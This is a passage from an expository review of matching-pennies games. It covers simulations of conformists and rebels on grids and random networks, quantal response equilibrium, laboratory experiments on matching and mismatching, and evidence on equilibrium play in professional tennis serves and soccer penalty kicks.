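The simulations started from random choices, but crowds still formed. Suppose that all dissatisfied rebels switch at once, and that all the coins are reversed in the record of every second round. In that record, a rebel who moves away from the neighbours' majority looks like a conformist who joins it. Apart from ties, rebels who move together must therefore form continents as conformists do, except that each continent changes sides every round. Cao and his co-authors saw continents and strips in these runs. At p = 0.98, dissatisfied rebels fail to switch too rarely to disturb the crowd, but at p = 0.85 they fail 15 percent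 of the time, which is apparently enough to break up the continents and let a maze form.

An all-rebel network always has a pure equilibrium, so any failure to reach one comes from how the rebels move. For any p below 1, there is some chance that only one dissatisfied rebel switches in a given round, and each such switch raises the potential function. Play on a finite grid must therefore reach an equilibrium eventually, and "none" means none within 5,000 rounds. At p = 1, all dissatisfied rebels switch at once, so play can cycle instead. In those runs each rebel either switched every round or never did, as expected from the proof that cycles have length one or two.

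### Whether satisfaction is cooperation

Cao and colleagues call the share of satisfied players the "cooperation degree" and conclude that selfish, short-sighted players can cooperate very well. But a high share of satisfied players is not necessarily cooperation in the usual game-theoretic sense, which is that players either give something up for each other's benefit or gain jointly. The simulated players consider only their own payoffs, and the share of satisfied players can rise without any joint gain.

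The share of satisfied players can differ even when the total payoff is the same. Suppose conformists occupy the white squares of a chessboard and rebels the black ones, and each player's neighbours are the players on the four squares that share a side with its own. Every link is then competitive. On average, 11 in 16 players are satisfied when everyone tosses a coin, and all of them are satisfied in a pure equilibrium. In both cases the total payoff is zero and the average player likes exactly half its neighbours.

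The share of liked neighbours is a better guide to joint gain. On the grid, a player who likes a share s of its eight neighbours has a payoff of 8(2s − 1), so the rise in the average share from 0.5 to 0.73 lifts the average payoff from 0 to about 3.7, out of a possible 8. All of this gain comes from links between players of the same type.

### Rewired rings

Cao and his co-authors checked their results on the small-world networks of Duncan Watts and Steven Strogatz, which are more like real social networks. These networks start as a ring in which each player is linked to the nearest players on both sides. Then, with probability q, one end of each link moves to a randomly chosen player. As q rises from 0 to 1, the network changes from a regular ring to one with almost completely random links.

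All these networks had 200 players, each with 8 to 58 neighbours on average. Varying the number of neighbours, q, r and p produced 7,260 settings, again with ten runs each.

| Average over all settings | Grid | Rewired rings |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied players | 0.97 | 0.80 |
| Neighbours a player likes | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| Runs that reached a pure equilibrium | not given | 0.45 |
| Players who like all their neighbours | not given | 0.09 |

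These averages weight every setting equally, including those with only one type of player and those in which all dissatisfied players switch at once, so the 45 percent figure is not the chance that a typical social network will settle. Pure equilibria were most common when nearly all the players were of one type and rarest when the types were evenly mixed.

More neighbours made players harder to satisfy. Part of this difference appears even under coin tossing, because ties become rarer as the number of neighbours grows. A player with 8 neighbours is then satisfied 64 percent of the time, compared with 55 percent for a player with 58.

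The share of satisfied players was highest on regular rings, almost as high on fully rewired networks, and lowest at q = 0.1. With 58 neighbours, raising q from 0.1 to 1 satisfied more players and raised the study's "cooperation degree", but lowered the average share of neighbours that players liked. Cao and colleagues interpret this as a move towards equality, with more players accepting a compromise.

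At a referee's suggestion, they also rewired a grid of 441 players. Three of the four measures were nearly the same as on the rings of 200. The fourth, the frequency of pure equilibria, differed more. They expected it to fall with size, since a single dissatisfied player is enough to rule out a pure equilibrium.

### A chessboard with only competitive links

In *Evolutionary matching-pennies game on bipartite regular networks* (2014), the physicists Szabó, Varga and Borsos simulated the all-competitive chessboard with between 250,000 and 4 million players. They also used random networks in which every player has four neighbours of the other type.

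Their players make mistakes. At each step, one player chosen at random considers switching, and does so with probability

1/(1 + e^(−g/K)),

where g is the gain from switching and K is the amount of noise. With K = 1, a player who would gain 4 switches 98 percent of the time, and one who would lose 4 switches 2 percent of the time.

Both types soon play heads half the time, and neighbours' choices are uncorrelated at every level of noise. Szabó and colleagues found a slight tendency for players two steps apart to differ. On the chessboard this correlation is less than 0.0002, compared with 0.25 for perfect agreement, and it is weaker still on the random networks. At any given moment, play therefore looks almost exactly like the half-and-half profile.

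Individual players nevertheless keep switching, and each linked pair tends to go round the four-step cycle of matching pennies in one direction. This breaks detailed balance, the condition in which every switch is as common as its reverse. Szabó and his co-authors measured the imbalance by the entropy production, which is zero under detailed balance. It grows in proportion to 1/K as the noise K approaches zero, and falls in proportion to 1/K² when K is large compared with the payoffs.

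The chessboard has pure equilibria, such as diagonal stripes two squares wide, alternately heads and tails, which give every player two neighbours playing heads and two playing tails. But in a pure equilibrium of an all-competitive network every player is indifferent, and under this rule an indifferent player switches half the time, however small the noise, so play leaves the equilibrium at once. In the simulations on the grid of 1,681, indifferent players did not switch, and under that rule the stripes would last forever. The treatment of ties can therefore determine whether players stop switching. When Szabó and his co-authors stopped indifferent players from switching at very low noise, they found much stronger correlations.

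Another version of the model blends the two motives within each link, instead of making some links competitive and others cooperative. Both players want to differ, which supports two chessboard patterns, heads on white or heads on black. Adding a small matching pennies component makes one player care less about differing and the other care more. At a strength of 0.2, the first gains 0.6 from differing and the second gains 1.4. The patterns survive but tolerate less noise. The noise level K above which they disappear falls from 1.135 to 0.927 on the chessboard and from 1.443 to 1.219 on the random networks.

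Szabó and Szolnoki (2015), in *Congestion phenomena caused by matching pennies in evolutionary games*, found that when the two matching outcomes have unequal payoffs, adding a similar amount of matching pennies makes one of the two chessboard patterns take over the whole grid. This competitive part of the game pushes each pair around its four profiles, and the pair passes through one matching profile more slowly than the other. Probability builds up in the profile just before the slow one, like traffic before a narrow stretch of road, and this favors the pattern that contains it. Reversing the sign of the competitive part favors the other pattern.

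### One type of player with two motives

In a third kind of model, all the players are alike, and each wants both to fit in and to stand out. Golman, Jain and Saraf (2019), in *Hipsters and the Cool*, let each player choose a number, which stands for a style. The payoff is

−(distance from the average of the people the player observes)² − λ × (number of those people with exactly the same style),

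where λ is the strength of the wish to be unique. If everybody observes everybody, the game has a potential function, and players who keep making changes that benefit them must reach a pure equilibrium.

Golman and his co-authors then generated 100 networks of 100 people with tightly knit groups. Each person observed at most five others, who did not necessarily observe that person in return. With λ = 1.5, 99.9 percent of the trials had not settled after 30,000 steps. When they made every link mutual, 98.7 percent of the trials settled.

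One-way links matter because players can upset people they do not observe. The simplest example is a version of Jordan's game in which each of three people in a ring observes the next and wants to be one step away from that person's style.

A later version by Golman, Bugbee and colleagues, in *Hipsters and the Cool*, ran for up to a million steps and varied λ, the strength of the wish to be unique. It used 25 networks with one-way links and three ways of describing a style, and repeated each combination ten times, for a total of 750 trials at each value of λ.

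| λ | Trials that settled |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 68.5% |
| 1.5 | 18% |
| 5 | 1.3% |

Slow convergence is unlikely to explain most of the failures to settle. When everyone observed everyone, all 90 trials settled within 2,000 steps, and on the networks, the trials that settled usually did so early. For one network of eight people with eight possible styles, Golman and colleagues checked all of the nearly 17 million profiles and found no pure equilibrium. On some larger networks, only some trials settled. These networks have an equilibrium, but play can enter a region it cannot leave.

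These results do not apply directly to the conformist–rebel game, where every link is mutual and the conflict comes from the players' opposite aims. In Golman's model, play fails to settle mainly because attention between players is one-way.

### Searching larger random networks

Pei and colleagues tested their theorem that pure equilibria vanish in large sparse random networks by generating networks of 100 to 1,500 players with an average of 4, 8 or 16 neighbours. In one set of networks, every pair of players had the same chance of a link. In the other, the numbers of neighbours followed an exponential distribution, which varies more from player to player. Each player chose among three actions. A quarter of the players were conformists, a quarter were rebels, and the other half were stubborn, divided equally among the actions.

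The simulations used 20 games for each size and average, and each game was started from ten random profiles. Players took turns choosing best responses, with a limit of 100 updates per player. A game counted as having a pure equilibrium if any of its ten runs converged. The share of such games fell as the networks grew, in both kinds of network.

The direction of this result agrees with the theorem, but the test is rough. Pei and colleagues note that the share is a lower bound, because play can miss an equilibrium that exists. The time limit is generous compared with the roughly ten updates per player that networks without conformist–rebel links usually need to settle. The sample of 20 networks is small, however. Even if 14 percent of all such networks had a pure equilibrium that the search could find, the chance of finding none in the sample would be about 5 percent.

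### Why the grid settles and random networks do not

Play found pure equilibria on a grid of 1,681 players, yet searches became less successful on random networks that were no larger. The simulations differ in several ways at once:

| Simulation | Neighbours per player | Stubborn players | Actions | Pure equilibrium reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues, grid | exactly 8 | none | 2 | in most settings |
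| Cao and colleagues, rewired rings | 8 to 58 on average | none | 2 | in 45% of runs |
| Szabó and colleagues, chessboard | exactly 4 | none | 2 | none, because indifferent players keep switching |
| Pei and colleagues, random networks | 4, 8 or 16 on average | half | 3 | less often as networks grow |

Part of the contrast arises because the researchers counted satisfied players, and almost everyone can be satisfied in a network that has no pure equilibrium. If 1,680 of the 1,681 players on the grid are satisfied, the share rounds to 100 percent, but the profile is not an equilibrium. The average of 0.97 would therefore be compatible with the theorem even if pure equilibria were rare on the grid.

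With two actions, a blocking pair can form only between players with odd numbers of neighbours, so the grid, where every player has an even number, has none. An even number makes such conflicts easier to settle. Suppose a conformist and a rebel are linked and all their other neighbours are stubborn. If the conformist has eight neighbours, one action has a majority among the seven stubborn ones. A conformist who takes that action is satisfied whatever the rebel does, because the rebel can at most create a tie. The rebel can then adjust to the conformist's action, and both are satisfied. In a large random network where every pair has the same chance of a link, about half the players have an odd number of neighbours.

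**Regular and random links.** Random networks also contain players with very few neighbours, who can form small traps, such as a rebel whose neighbours include two conformists with no other links. With an average of four neighbours, about 7 percent of players have only one. The fully rewired rings are not a fair test of whether such traps matter, because Watts and Strogatz's method leaves each player with at least half its original number of links, so even in their most random networks every player has at least four neighbours. These traps cannot be the whole explanation, because the searches also failed more often as networks with an average of 16 neighbours grew, and only about one player in 550,000 has a single link in those networks.

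Stubborn players cannot change their choices to resolve a conflict with a neighbour, as ordinary players can. The grid had no stubborn players, but they made up half the population in the random networks. Even so, in the simulations Cao and colleagues ran for *Network games with heterogeneous players*, play reached pure equilibria when few links joined conformists to rebels. More of the conformists' stubborn neighbours chose one action than the other, so the conformists had a majority to match. When there were many links between conformists and rebels, play oscillated.

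The simulations on a grid of 1,681 players also leave open what would happen on a much larger grid. Types are assigned at random, so any small arrangement of conformists and rebels is almost certain to appear somewhere if the grid is big enough. If even one such arrangement rules out a pure equilibrium whatever the surrounding players do, very large grids will almost never have a pure equilibrium. The blocking pair cannot rule one out in this way, but a larger arrangement might. Simulations that add stubborn players to the grid, or remove them from the random networks, would help separate these causes.

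## How people play in laboratories and in sport

To learn how people choose, economists pay volunteers to play matching pennies in laboratories and study professional athletes, who face similar games for much larger rewards.

The plain game is a weak test of the theory, because even someone who has never heard of equilibrium would choose heads about as often as tails when nothing distinguishes them. *Edgar Allan Poe's riddle* (Eliaz and Rubinstein, 2011) recounts that Mookherjee and Sopher showed subjects a table of payoffs in 1994 and reported no significant departure from the mixed equilibrium. Experiments with unequal prizes are a stronger test.

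### A larger prize for matching on heads

In equilibrium, a larger prize for matching on heads changes the mismatcher's play but not the matcher's. Ochs tested this in 1995 with a prize four times as large as the matcher's other prize. Turocy (2016), in *Doing statistical game theory*, gives the shares of heads in each block of rounds:

| Rounds | Matchers on heads | Mismatchers on heads |
|---|---|---|
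| 1–16 | 52.7% | 36.6% |
| 17–32 | 57.3% | 39.3% |
| 33–48 | 61.0% | 30.2% |
| 49–52 | 45.5% | 28.5% |
| Equilibrium | 50% | 20% |

Through the first 48 rounds, the matchers showed heads, the side with the larger prize, more and more often. The last block reverses this trend, but it contains only four rounds. The mismatchers moved in the direction that theory predicts, but not far enough, so matchers could still earn more by showing heads. In the first 16 rounds, heads earned a matcher 4 × 0.366 = 1.46 units on average, and tails only 0.63. Showing heads every time would have earned a matcher the most, but the matchers showed heads in barely more than half the rounds.

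Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt found a much stronger response in *Ten Little Treasures of Game Theory and Ten Intuitive Contradictions* (2001), where people played only once. When a win paid 80 cents and a loss 40, 48 percent of matchers showed heads. When matching on heads paid $3.20, 96 percent did, and when it paid 44 cents, only 8 percent did. The mismatchers stayed closer to equilibrium. They showed heads 16 percent of the time when the matcher's prize was $3.20 (12.5 percent in equilibrium) and 80 percent when it was 44 cents (91 percent in equilibrium). McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber (2000) also found that people's choices depend on their own payoffs in games of this kind.

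### Quantal response equilibrium

Ochs's subjects responded to payoffs, but less sharply than a Nash equilibrium requires. McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, proposed an equilibrium for such players. In a quantal response equilibrium, people choose better actions more often than worse ones, but not always, and they expect others to do the same. In the most common version, called logit, a player shows heads with probability

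1/(1 + e^(−λg)),

where g is the expected payoff from heads minus the expected payoff from tails, and λ measures how strongly the player responds to the difference. Szabó and colleagues' simulated players made mistakes according to the same formula, with 1/K in place of λ. At λ = 0 everyone tosses a fair coin, and as λ grows without limit, play approaches a Nash equilibrium. Each player's g depends on what the others do, so everyone's probabilities have to satisfy the formula together.

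In Ochs's game, this changes the prediction for matchers, who must now show heads more than half the time. If they showed heads half the time or less, mismatchers would do at least as well with heads as with tails, so they would show heads at least half the time. Heads would then earn matchers far more than tails, and matchers would show it more than half the time, which contradicts the assumption. Because matchers favour heads, mismatchers must favour tails. Mismatchers must still show heads more than 20 percent of the time, since otherwise heads would not be the better choice for matchers.

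These limits allow 15 percent of all possible pairs of frequencies. The frequencies in Ochs's first three blocks fall within the limits, but those in the final four rounds do not.

Within these limits, the logit formula fits some blocks of rounds better than others. Turocy estimated λ separately for each block. For rounds 33 to 48, the fitted shares of heads are 61.4 and 30.1 percent, almost exactly what Ochs observed. For the first 16 rounds, the fitted share for matchers is 61.6 percent, about nine points too high. The estimates of λ for the three long blocks are 1.8, 1.6 and 3.3. For the last four rounds, one estimation method gives a λ so high that play should be at the Nash equilibrium, while another gives zero, which means that players choose heads and tails with equal probability.

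Short records contain little information about λ, which is part of the trouble. Turocy simulated 100 samples of 50 rounds with a true λ of 1.5. The first method's estimates averaged 1.5 but ranged from 0 to 5.2.

Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007) raised a more basic objection in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*. They proved that without further assumptions about the errors people make, quantal response equilibrium can account for any behaviour in any game, so a good fit would not be evidence for it. *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium* (2005) answers an earlier version of this objection by adding four conditions: probabilities change smoothly with payoffs, every action has some chance of being chosen, raising an action's payoff makes it more likely, and better actions are more likely than worse ones. These conditions alone produce the 15 percent region, so Ochs's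 data could have contradicted the theory.

Goeree and Holt's results also satisfy the conditions, but no single λ can produce them. With 16 percent of mismatchers choosing heads, a matcher with the $3.20 prize could expect an average of 85 cents from heads and 74 cents from tails, and 96 percent of matchers chose heads despite the small difference. Mismatchers could expect 37 cents more from tails than from heads, yet 16 percent of them chose heads. To fit both groups, the logit formula would need a λ for matchers about six times the λ for mismatchers. The large prize may have drawn matchers to heads for reasons that have little to do with average payoffs.

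Goeree and colleagues added risk aversion to the model and estimated it together with λ. In Ochs's game, the matcher can win nothing, 1 or 4, and a risk-averse matcher values the 4 at less than four times the 1. If the matcher values the 4 at only twice the 1, the mismatcher's equilibrium share of heads rises from 20 to 33 percent, which is close to what Ochs observed. The matcher's equilibrium share stays at one half, because the mismatcher has only two possible payoffs. Risk aversion can therefore explain much of the mismatchers' behaviour without quantal response, but it cannot explain why matchers chose heads more than half the time.

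### Whether matching is easier than mismatching

In Edgar Allan Poe's story "The Purloined Letter", an eight-year-old boy wins all the marbles in his school by guessing whether other boys are holding an odd or an even number. The boy is the guesser, who has to match. In theory the mismatcher has an equal chance of winning, and Eliaz and Rubinstein tested whether this is true of real players.

Eliaz and Rubinstein paired students at New York University at random for 24 rounds and paid 50 cents for each win. One player moved first, but the other could not see the choice, so the order should not have mattered. In one version, the players were called "misleader" and "guesser". Another version dropped these names, and one player, the matcher, won if the sum of two numbers was even, while the other won if it was odd.

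| Version | Pairs | Matcher moved | Rounds the matcher won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleader and guesser | 55 | second | 52.6% |
| Misleader and guesser | 29 | first | 48.6% |
| Odd and even | 29 | second | 54.2% |
| Odd and even | 26 | first | 52.1% |

Only the two results with the matcher moving second are statistically significant at the 5 percent level. Eliaz and Rubinstein conclude that matching is an advantage whichever player moves first, but the guessers who moved first lost slightly more than they won. Over all four groups, matchers won 52 percent of 3,336 rounds, which is a little more than two standard errors above one half if the rounds are independent. Matchers probably have a small advantage, but it remains unclear how it depends on the order of moves.

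In a fifth version, the players built a two-letter word together. One chose "a" or "i", the other chose "s" or "t", and each won on two of the four words. Neither player had to match or mismatch anything, and the second mover won 51.1 percent of rounds, which is consistent with even odds.

Eliaz and Rubinstein suggest two reasons for the matcher's edge. A matcher copies the choice they predict the opponent will make, while a mismatcher has to reverse it, and this extra mental step invites mistakes. The word "guesser" may also prompt people to look for patterns, while "misleader" prompts them to try to seem random. In their simulations, either difference alone produced an edge of about the observed size.

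The guessers' advantage did not appear to come from one number being more popular. Based on how often players chose each number overall, guessers should have won 49.96 percent of rounds in the misleader–guesser game. The advantage also persisted with practice, as guessers won an average of 6.2 of the first 12 rounds and 6.4 of the last 12.

An edge of this size grows if play continues until one player is several wins ahead. A guesser who wins 52.6 percent of rounds has a 60 percent chance of being the first to lead by four wins, and a 70 percent chance of being the first to lead by eight.

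### People who try to be random

When psychologists ask people to write down a random sequence of zeros and ones, people usually switch between them more than half the time. They think long runs of the same number look too regular to be random, although a fair coin produces such runs quite often. An opponent who notices this habit can win more than half the rounds by predicting a switch.

Eliaz and Rubinstein expected the players in their experiment to switch choices more often than they repeated them, but found the opposite. In the misleader–guesser game, misleaders repeated their previous choice 55 percent of the time and guessers 57 percent, and in the other versions the figures ranged from 53 to 60 percent. People who play against an opponent react to wins and losses as well as trying to look random. After a match, misleaders repeated their choice 58 percent of the time and guessers 61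 percent, which made a second match slightly more likely than not. But this explains less than half of the guessers' advantage, and the pattern did not appear in the odd-and-even game.

The more general finding about matching pennies is therefore that choices depend on earlier ones, not that players alternate too often. This dependence also appears in a well-known experiment by Barry O'Neill (1987), in which 25 pairs played 105 rounds, with each player choosing one of four cards in each round. In equilibrium, each player uses three of the cards 20 percent of the time and the fourth 40 percent, and the first player wins 40 percent of rounds. O'Neill concluded that his subjects confirmed the theory, but Brown and Rosenthal examined individual players in 1990 and found that their choices depended strongly on what had happened before.

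Average win rates are a poor test of equilibrium play because they change little when players depart from it. In matching pennies, if both players show heads 60 percent of the time, they match 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52 percent of the time. Each player is ten percentage points from the equilibrium frequency of 50 percent, but the win rate changes by only two. Eliaz and Rubinstein report the same effect among visitors to a teaching website who played O'Neill's game. The visitors' choices differed significantly from the equilibrium, yet the first player's chance of winning was 40.3 percent, close to the equilibrium value of 40 percent.

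People may depart from equilibrium in this way because they intend the right probabilities but randomise poorly, or because they intend the wrong ones. To separate these explanations, Shachat (2002), in *Mixed strategy play and the minimax hypothesis*, had subjects in O'Neill's game specify their mixed strategies directly, with a device to randomise for them. Their choices still did not agree with the equilibrium. *Mixed strategies in an unprofitable game* describes a similar experiment with two actions per player, in a game where the equilibrium strategy has an expected payoff no higher than the player could guarantee with a safer strategy. The matching-pennies game with a prize of 3 on heads has this property. Subjects chose probabilities far from both the equilibrium and the safe strategy, and quantal response equilibrium predicted their average choices well.

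### What equilibrium means for a tennis serve

Students in these experiments understand the rules, but an hour in a laboratory gives them little time or reason to learn to play well. Professional athletes have practiced their game for years and play for large prizes. Walker and Wooders (2001) were the first to test the theory on professional athletes, using about 3,000 serves from ten men's championship tennis matches.

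In tennis, the server aims to the receiver's left or right, and the receiver leans to one side in anticipation. The receiver wants to lean towards the ball and the server wants the opposite, so the receiver is the matcher and the server is the mismatcher. *Expertise, gender, and equilibrium play* (Gauriot, Page and Wooders, 2023) gives an example in which the receiver leans left two thirds of the time and the server wins 65 percent of points whether the serve goes left or right.

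Theory makes two predictions about this game.

1. A server should win equally often with serves to the left and to the right.
2. The direction of a serve should not depend on earlier serves or on the score, since any pattern would help the receiver.

The first prediction depends on the receiver, whose mix makes the two serve directions equally good, and the second depends on the server. A server who alternates too often violates the second prediction, but both directions can remain equally successful if the receiver never notices.

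Walker and Wooders found that success rates in tennis agreed with the prediction that serves in either direction win equally often. They also found that servers switched direction too often for their serves to be independent, as the theory predicts they should be. Hsu, Huang and Tang (2007) found that serves were independent, and Spiliopoulos (2018) tried to resolve this disagreement in *Randomization and serial dependence in professional tennis matches*.

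### Success rates in 465,262 serves

Gauriot and colleagues used records from Hawk-Eye, a camera system that tracks the ball, for more than 3,000 professional matches between 2005 and 2009. After they removed games with data errors, 465,262 serves remained. The table gives the percentage of points the server won. The deuce court is the right side of the server's half, and the ad court is the left.

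| Serve | Men, to the left | Men, to the right | Women, to the left | Women, to the right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, deuce court | 65.0 | 64.7 | 57.9 | 56.6 |
| First, ad court | 63.9 | 63.8 | 56.6 | 56.0 |
| Second, deuce court | 52.5 | 52.0 | 46.3 | 45.6 |
| Second, ad court | 52.0 | 52.7 | 44.3 | 46.1 |

These averages are close, but they are not a proper test, because the differences cancel out if serving left works better in half the matches and serving right works better in the other half. Gauriot and colleagues therefore treated each combination of server, service court and type of serve within a match as a separate game. For men's first serves, this gives 7,198 games with an average of 31 serves each.

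A single game of that size provides little evidence. If a server wins 64 percent of points, the gap in win rates between left and right must be about 34 percentage points for a standard test to have an even chance of detecting it. Combining thousands of games makes smaller gaps detectable. If the two directions are equally good in every game, 5 percent of the tests should reject equality at the 5 percent level by chance, and 10 percent at the 10 percent level. The p-values should be spread evenly between 0 and 1.

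At the 5 percent level, the share of rejections was 5.06 percent on men's first serves and 5.02 percent on their second serves, and 5.35 and 4.86 percent on women's. Gauriot and colleagues then compared the full set of p-values with an even spread. A small number of serves allows only a few possible p-values, so their method includes a random draw, and they repeated the comparison 10,000 times on the same data. The comparison rejected equality in only one repetition on men's first serves and in 2.6 percent on their second serves, but in 45 percent on women's first serves and 16 percent on their second serves.

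The men's result strongly confirms the first prediction, given how many serves the test uses. The evidence for women's first serves is ambiguous. When Gauriot and colleagues divided the women's matches by the receiver's ranking, they found no conflict with equilibrium when the receiver was in the upper half and a clear conflict when she was in the lower half. Theory predicts this if skill matters, because the receiver is the player who equalises the two directions. They suggest that mistakes may hurt receivers more in men's tennis, where the serve is faster and the server wins 64 percent of points, compared with 58 percent in women's.

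The same test rejected the hypothesis of equal success rates every time when applied to the 5,250 choices in O'Neill's card experiment. Professional tennis players of both sexes are therefore much closer to equilibrium than his subjects were, even though the test can detect far smaller errors in the tennis data.

The players fit the second prediction less well. Although these professionals face the same opponent for hours, both men and women served in patterns, and the women's patterns were significantly stronger. Higher-ranked men were less predictable than lower-ranked men.

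### A challenge to the tennis results

Axel Anderson and three co-authors used data from the Match Charting Project and reached a less favourable conclusion in *Disequilibrium play in tennis* (2025). According to *Predicting Tennis Serve directions with Machine Learning* (2026), they rejected the prediction that a server's chance of winning the service game is the same for all serve directions. They argued that a strategy found by dynamic programming, a method that accounts for the later consequences of each choice, would win more often than the players' own mixing.

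Gauriot and colleagues measure success by the chance of winning a point, while Anderson and his co-authors use the chance of winning a service game, which takes at least four points. In the standard model, both measures lead to the same strategy because every point is a separate game. If one serve affects the next, for example because a repeated serve is more accurate or easier to read, the best strategies for the two can differ. Servers could then have equal success on single points and still have a better plan available for the whole game.

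The model also assumes that the receiver chooses a side before seeing anything useful. Professional receivers return most first serves, and *Predicting Tennis Serve directions with Machine Learning* suggests this is because they have learned to predict where serves will go. To the extent that receivers react to the server's movements, the serve is no longer a game of matching pennies.

### Penalty kicks

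A penalty kick resembles matching pennies even more closely, because the kicker and goalkeeper have so little time to react to each other. But each player takes part in few penalty kicks, and the same two players rarely face each other again, so researchers have to combine kicks against different opponents, whose strengths and equilibrium probabilities may differ.

Chiappori, Levitt and Groseclose (2002) looked for predictions that remain valid when data from different kickers and goalkeepers are pooled. They tested these predictions on 459 kicks, every penalty in the top French and Italian leagues over three years. In their model, both players choose left, centre or right. One of the predictions is that kickers choose the centre more often than goalkeepers do, and in the data they did.

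They also tested whether each of the 27 kickers with at least five kicks had the same success rate across directions. The test rejected equal success at the 10 percent level for five kickers, compared with the 2.7 expected by chance. If the tests are independent, five or more rejections would occur about one time in eight even if every kicker were in equilibrium, so the result is weak evidence against the theory.

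Palacios-Huerta (2003) studied 1,417 penalty kicks and concentrated on 22 kickers and 20 goalkeepers who had each taken part in at least 30. He tested whether each kicker scored at the same rate to the left and right, and rejected this hypothesis at the 5 percent level for only two kickers, compared with the 1.1 rejections expected by chance. Gauriot and colleagues object that he ignored the change of opponent from one kick to the next.

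The small number of kicks per player is an even greater limitation. Suppose a kicker shoots 15 times to each side and scores 80 percent of the time. His true scoring rates on the two sides would have to differ by almost 30 percentage points for the test to have an even chance of detecting the difference. A kicker whose true rates were 85 percent on one side and 75 percent on the other would usually pass the test, though he could gain by changing his mix. Both penalty studies are consistent with equilibrium, but they do not rule out departures large enough to matter to a professional.

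### Whether experts play well in the laboratory

To test whether athletes have learned to be unpredictable in general or only in their sport, researchers have had them play abstract games. Palacios-Huerta and Volij reported in 2008 that professional soccer players stayed close to equilibrium in the laboratory. Levitt, List and Reiley could not reproduce this result in 2010, and in the same year Wooders argued that the 2008 data were inconsistent with equilibrium.

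Levitt, List and Sadoff (2011) had expert chess players play the centipede game, in which two people take turns deciding whether to stop or to pass a growing sum of money. Working backward from the last move shows that the first player should stop at once. Chess players practise this kind of reasoning constantly, but those in the study played much as students do.

The evidence so far suggests that professionals' skill is specific to their sport. Tennis professionals may reach equal success rates without knowing what a mixed strategy is, because a receiver who leans the wrong way loses points and adjusts. Selection could have the same effect, since players who never adjust may not reach the main courts, where tournaments installed the cameras. In either case, someone new to a game lacks the experience that made the professional hard to beat.

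### From pairs to populations and networks

Friedman and Zhao (2021), in *When are mixed equilibria relevant?*, compared two ways of matching people in the laboratory. In some sessions each player faced one random opponent at a time, and in others each player's payoff depended on the opposing group's average choice. Both games had a unique Nash equilibrium that differed from the safest strategy. The equilibrium predicted play relatively well when people faced the group average, and it predicted play better than the safest strategy did in every version.

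This supports interpreting a mixed equilibrium as a description of a population. Payoffs also depend less on luck when people play against an average, so they can more easily see which action is doing better. A population of conformists and rebels might still not settle down, since Matsuyama's cycles arise when people meet their own type as well as the other.

Experimenters can make anyone a conformist by paying them to match their neighbours, or a rebel by paying them to differ. They can use a network with only one type to study whether people reach a pure equilibrium when one must exist, and how often conformists get stuck choosing different actions. But such a network has no competitive pairs, in which one player wants to match and the other wants to differ. Two-player matching pennies consists of just one such pair. To study how cooperation between some players affects competition between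 others, an experiment needs both types on the same network.

The path of two conformists followed by a rebel would make a useful first case. In its pure equilibria, the conformist in the middle is indifferent between heads and tails. If the two end players respond to payoffs equally sharply, the only quantal response equilibrium is for all three to play heads half the time, however large λ is. This is because when the middle player favours one action, the end players shift by the same amount in opposite directions. The middle player therefore expects the same payoff from either action and plays each half the time, which leaves the end players indifferent too.

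Without the rebel, the two conformists could coordinate despite their mistakes. At λ = 2, with a penny at stake, they have a quantal response equilibrium in which each shows heads 98 percent of the time. Adding one rebel at the end of the path would remove this equilibrium. If people on the path of three still kept to a pure equilibrium, it would probably be because the middle player is indifferent and so doesn't switch, like the indifferent simulated players on Cao and colleagues' grid. The middle player might also avoid switching out of kindness, because a steady choice lets both neighbours earn their penny. Hiding the neighbours' payoffs from the middle player would help distinguish these explanations.
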